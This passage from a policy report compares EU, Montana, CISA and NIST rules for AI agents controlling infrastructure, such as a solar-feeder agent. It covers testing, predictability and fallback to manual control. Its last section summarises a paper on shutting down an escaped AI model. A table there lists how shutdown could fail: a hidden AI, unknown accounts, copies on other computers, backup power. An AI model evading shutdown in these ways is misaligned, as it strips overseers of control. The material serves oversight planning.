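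Montana's law covers 22 kinds of facility, including power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks, but only when the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), an analysis by MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, notes that the law lists many routine tasks that do not count but does not define the term further. It is therefore unclear whether the law covers the solar agent, because nearly all of its decisions are minor but any one of them could damage equipment.

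CISA's guidance covers all machine learning and AI agents in operational technology, and its advice varies with how directly the AI affects control. Operators can put an advisory system's recommendations through their usual procedure for approving changes. If the AI changes the control logic itself, CISA advises operators to add points at which a person can step in, for example when a measurement crosses a safety threshold or an independent sensor disagrees. This is less demanding than having a person approve every action, and more practical for an agent that makes frequent small changes.

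### What an operator must show before use

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires suppliers to identify the risks, reduce them, and judge that any remaining risk is acceptable. Before each system goes into use, they must test it against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. Of the four texts, the Act comes closest to requiring a deployment gate.

The Act does not set the thresholds, so the solar agent's supplier could choose a limit of one catastrophe in 1,000 years, or 95 per cent agreement with human operators' past decisions, which would reveal almost nothing about catastrophes. European technical standards may eventually narrow the choice, but their delay was one reason the duties were postponed.

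Suppliers also assess their own compliance. Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometrics, such as facial recognition, can currently require assessment by an outside body. An infrastructure supplier can therefore set the pass mark, run the test and declare that the system has passed. In the safety case for the solar feeder, by contrast, an independent assessor must sign the claims that depend most on judgement.

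A utility can ask for more in its contract. The Commission suggests that critical entities require compliance with the Act when they buy AI systems, which they can do without revealing that a government has designated them as critical. A contract could also specify the threshold and the test conditions, and give the utility the right to see every failed run.

Montana's law requires no evidence before deployment. *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system*, a section of the Montana Code Annotated (2025), requires the operator to develop a risk management policy "after deploying the system" but sets no deadline. The policy must be reasonable and must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The section also cites an "ISO/IEC 4200 artificial intelligence standard", apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001. A plan the operator has prepared under federal requirements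 also satisfies the law.

A policy that an operator writes after deployment cannot stop an unsafe system from taking control. It might still be useful if it made the operator plan for failures, but the law does not require the operator to test the policy or show it to anyone.

The law may also make stricter state rules harder to introduce. It allows the government to restrict the lawful use of computing only where the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. According to MultiState, this is the strictest standard US courts apply, and governments find it very difficult to meet. A rule requiring simulation before AI controls a dam might well meet it, because the danger is obvious, but a rule covering all AI in all 22 kinds of facility would be easier to challenge.

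When MultiState reviewed related proposals in April 2025, no other state had copied Montana's infrastructure section. Arizona had passed a law barring local governments from restricting the use of computing power in people's homes. New Hampshire was considering a constitutional amendment on the right to compute, which had attracted less support. New York's later inquiry into utilities requires them to disclose their AI systems but does not require evidence that the systems are safe.

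CISA's advice on testing is more specific than either law. It says operators should start with test equipment that roughly imitates the plant, so they can find and fix problems quickly. They should then move to more realistic systems that include real hardware but do not run the live plant. They should put the AI into the live plant only after enough testing on those systems, and CISA treats this step as a further stage of testing. This order resembles the staged release of the solar agent.

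CISA does not say how much testing is enough. It gives a fictional example of an AI that predicts when an industrial generator will need maintenance. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25 per cent, maintenance costs fall by 15 per cent and the equipment becomes 10 per cent more effective. False alarms must also be "rare", but the example gives no figure. These measures may be adequate for an AI that only predicts maintenance, but an operator who used them for a closed-loop controller could approve a system that saves money but carries a rare risk of a serious accident.

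CISA also tells operators that, before they consider AI, they should ask whether an established technology would meet the need. This is good advice that neither law contains. If a fixed optimiser can set the export limits nearly as well as a language-model agent, the utility can use the optimiser and avoid most of the difficulty of proving the agent safe.

### Predictability and simulation

The European Parliament and the Council cite unpredictable behaviour as one of the dangers that justify the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act requires tests to ensure that these systems perform consistently for their intended purpose. It also requires them to be robust against errors and faults, which suppliers can achieve partly through backup or fail-safe plans.

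The Act does not say how many times a supplier must repeat a test or whether the supplier must reword the inputs. A supplier could test each situation once and report a high average score without learning whether the agent would do the same thing twice.

Sheh and Stanley list "deterministic behavior" among the stringent requirements of critical infrastructure. A deterministic system always produces the same output from the same input. Most language-model agents would fail a strict version of this requirement, including safe ones whose choices vary only within a harmless range.

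Some of Sheh and Stanley's examples suggest a looser requirement. One is an autonomous vehicle or robot with "deterministic fail-safe controllers", where only the mechanism that catches the AI's mistakes has to behave the same way every time. This is similar to the simplex architecture, and it would be a much better rule for language-model agents. In another example, operators watch a monitoring system for changes that take it outside "verified regions of validity". On the solar feeder, this would mean returning control to people when the weather or the switching arrangement differs from anything in the tests.

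The concept note does not specify which version NIST will choose. NIST published it on 7 April 2026 and asked operators and researchers for contributions. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, a page last updated on 30 September, mentions a separate draft framework for evaluating AI systems but no draft of the infrastructure guidance. On that page, NIST now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because of an executive order issued the day before the update. Operators looking for the finished guidance may need to search for both terms.

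On predictability, CISA calls it vital for operators to know the conditions in which an AI system can fail and to compare its false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose an AI monitors a feeder for dangerous voltages, and one reading in 10,000 is dangerous. If the AI catches every dangerous reading but also flags one safe reading in 100, it will produce about 100 false alarms for every real one. An operator told only that the AI is "99 per cent accurate" would not expect this, and would probably start ignoring the alarms.

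CISA is the only one of the four to give direct advice on simulation. It tells operators to "continuously validate and refine AI models in simulated environments before deployment". It does not ask them to estimate how often the AI would cause a catastrophe, so an operator could follow the advice by simulating a few hundred ordinary days. Under the AI Act, a supplier could use rare-event simulation to show that its system meets a probabilistic threshold, but the Act does not require this method or any other.

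CISA also advises operators to keep updating their models with new plant data to make them more accurate. Each update creates an untested version, so releasing updates in batches and testing each batch first would be safer, as with the solar agent's memory.

### Returning a plant to manual control

Under the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Organisations that operate such a system must give this job to people with the necessary skill, training and authority. The requirement for authority is important, given that operators at the Yokkaichi chemical plant phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI.

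A halt is not always safe for infrastructure. If the solar agent stops while its export limits are high, the limits stay high until something changes them. The utility needs a fallback that takes over, and the time available depends on the physics of the feeder. Suppose the voltage is 1.03 times its nominal value when the agent stops, the limit is 1.05, and the voltage can rise by 0.004 a minute:

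time until the limit = (1.05 − 1.03) / 0.004 = 5 minutes

If the solar plants take two minutes to respond, the fallback has to act within three minutes. Control room operators might manage this for one feeder, but not for 1,000, so the fallback would have to be automatic.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it, required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Operators also had to consider what disruption a shutdown might cause, prepare a fallback that would keep the facility running without the AI, and review and test that fallback every year.

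Legislators removed the shutdown requirement before the governor signed the act in April 2025, and the enacted section does not mention a fallback either. This was probably the wrong part to remove. The original duty required only that operators be able to work without the AI, which they can demonstrate in an afternoon. They could still use AI and did not have to prove a failure rate, which even careful operators would find difficult. Annual tests would also have shown whether staff still had the skills to run the plant.

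The bill left "a reasonable amount of time" undefined. It might mean three minutes for the solar feeder but hours for a reservoir that takes a day to fill. A better rule would require each operator to calculate how much time its own equipment allows and show in a drill that it can respond within that time.

CISA recommends most of the requirements that Montana dropped. It says operators should have a way to return any AI-controlled process to conventional automation or manual control. They should also set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant stops using the AI, and include ways to bypass or replace it in their emergency procedures. CISA also advises operators to negotiate contracts that let them disable AI features themselves. Without this right, a utility might have to shut down a new controller to turn off its AI.

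CISA also recommends that operators prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI permanent access back in. The main purpose is security, but this would also make the fallback easier, because an AI connected this way can only advise, and people can ignore it at any moment. The solar agent needs access to set export limits, but the utility can restrict it to a single narrow connection through the action gate, which staff can close without affecting anything else.

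### Stopping a model

Returning a feeder to manual control does not stop the AI model, which may still be serving other customers from a data centre. If a model has escaped its developer's control, a government may want to stop it everywhere. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, examines whether US authorities could do this by cutting off electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly.

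They describe cutting grid power as the last of six possible responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect the AI from networks and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
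| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or cannot be reached |
| Force internet companies to disconnect the data centre | Internet companies and the building's operator | One missed connection is enough to keep the AI online |
| Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the data centre running |

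Backup power is a real problem. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply. Authorities would also have to identify the building where the AI was running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to find.

If the companies involved do not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to make them act is a court order, which is too slow for an emergency that develops in minutes or hours. They think current policy proposals do not solve this problem because the proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and not on how to carry out that decision.

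The paper covers only US law. In its main scenario, which is hypothetical, a company builds an agent for commercial cyber operations on a licensed model, and the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. The paper assumes that the agent cannot quickly move to other computers. If it could, cutting the power would be unlikely to work even with a perfect law.

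The earlier responses matter more to a utility than the last one because the utility can cancel its agent's passwords and close the agent's connection to equipment without a court order or the developer's help. This works best if the agent never had direct access, as in TwinGridShield, where only the action gate can send commands. An agent that could create its own accounts would be much harder to remove.

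A successful national shutdown would also endanger infrastructure. If all the utilities in a region used agents built on the same model, stopping the model would disable every agent at once. Utilities with automatic fallbacks would lose some solar power, and the rest would all have to take manual control of their equipment at the same time, possibly while the AI was still attacking other systems. Officials who knew this might hesitate to order a shutdown.

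A duty like the one in Montana's original bill would therefore help the government as well as the operator, because officials could stop a dangerous model without causing blackouts. They would also need to know which utilities depend on which models. New York's new inventories will record only the kind of model, but officials would need its name, its version and the data centre where it runs to plan a shutdown.
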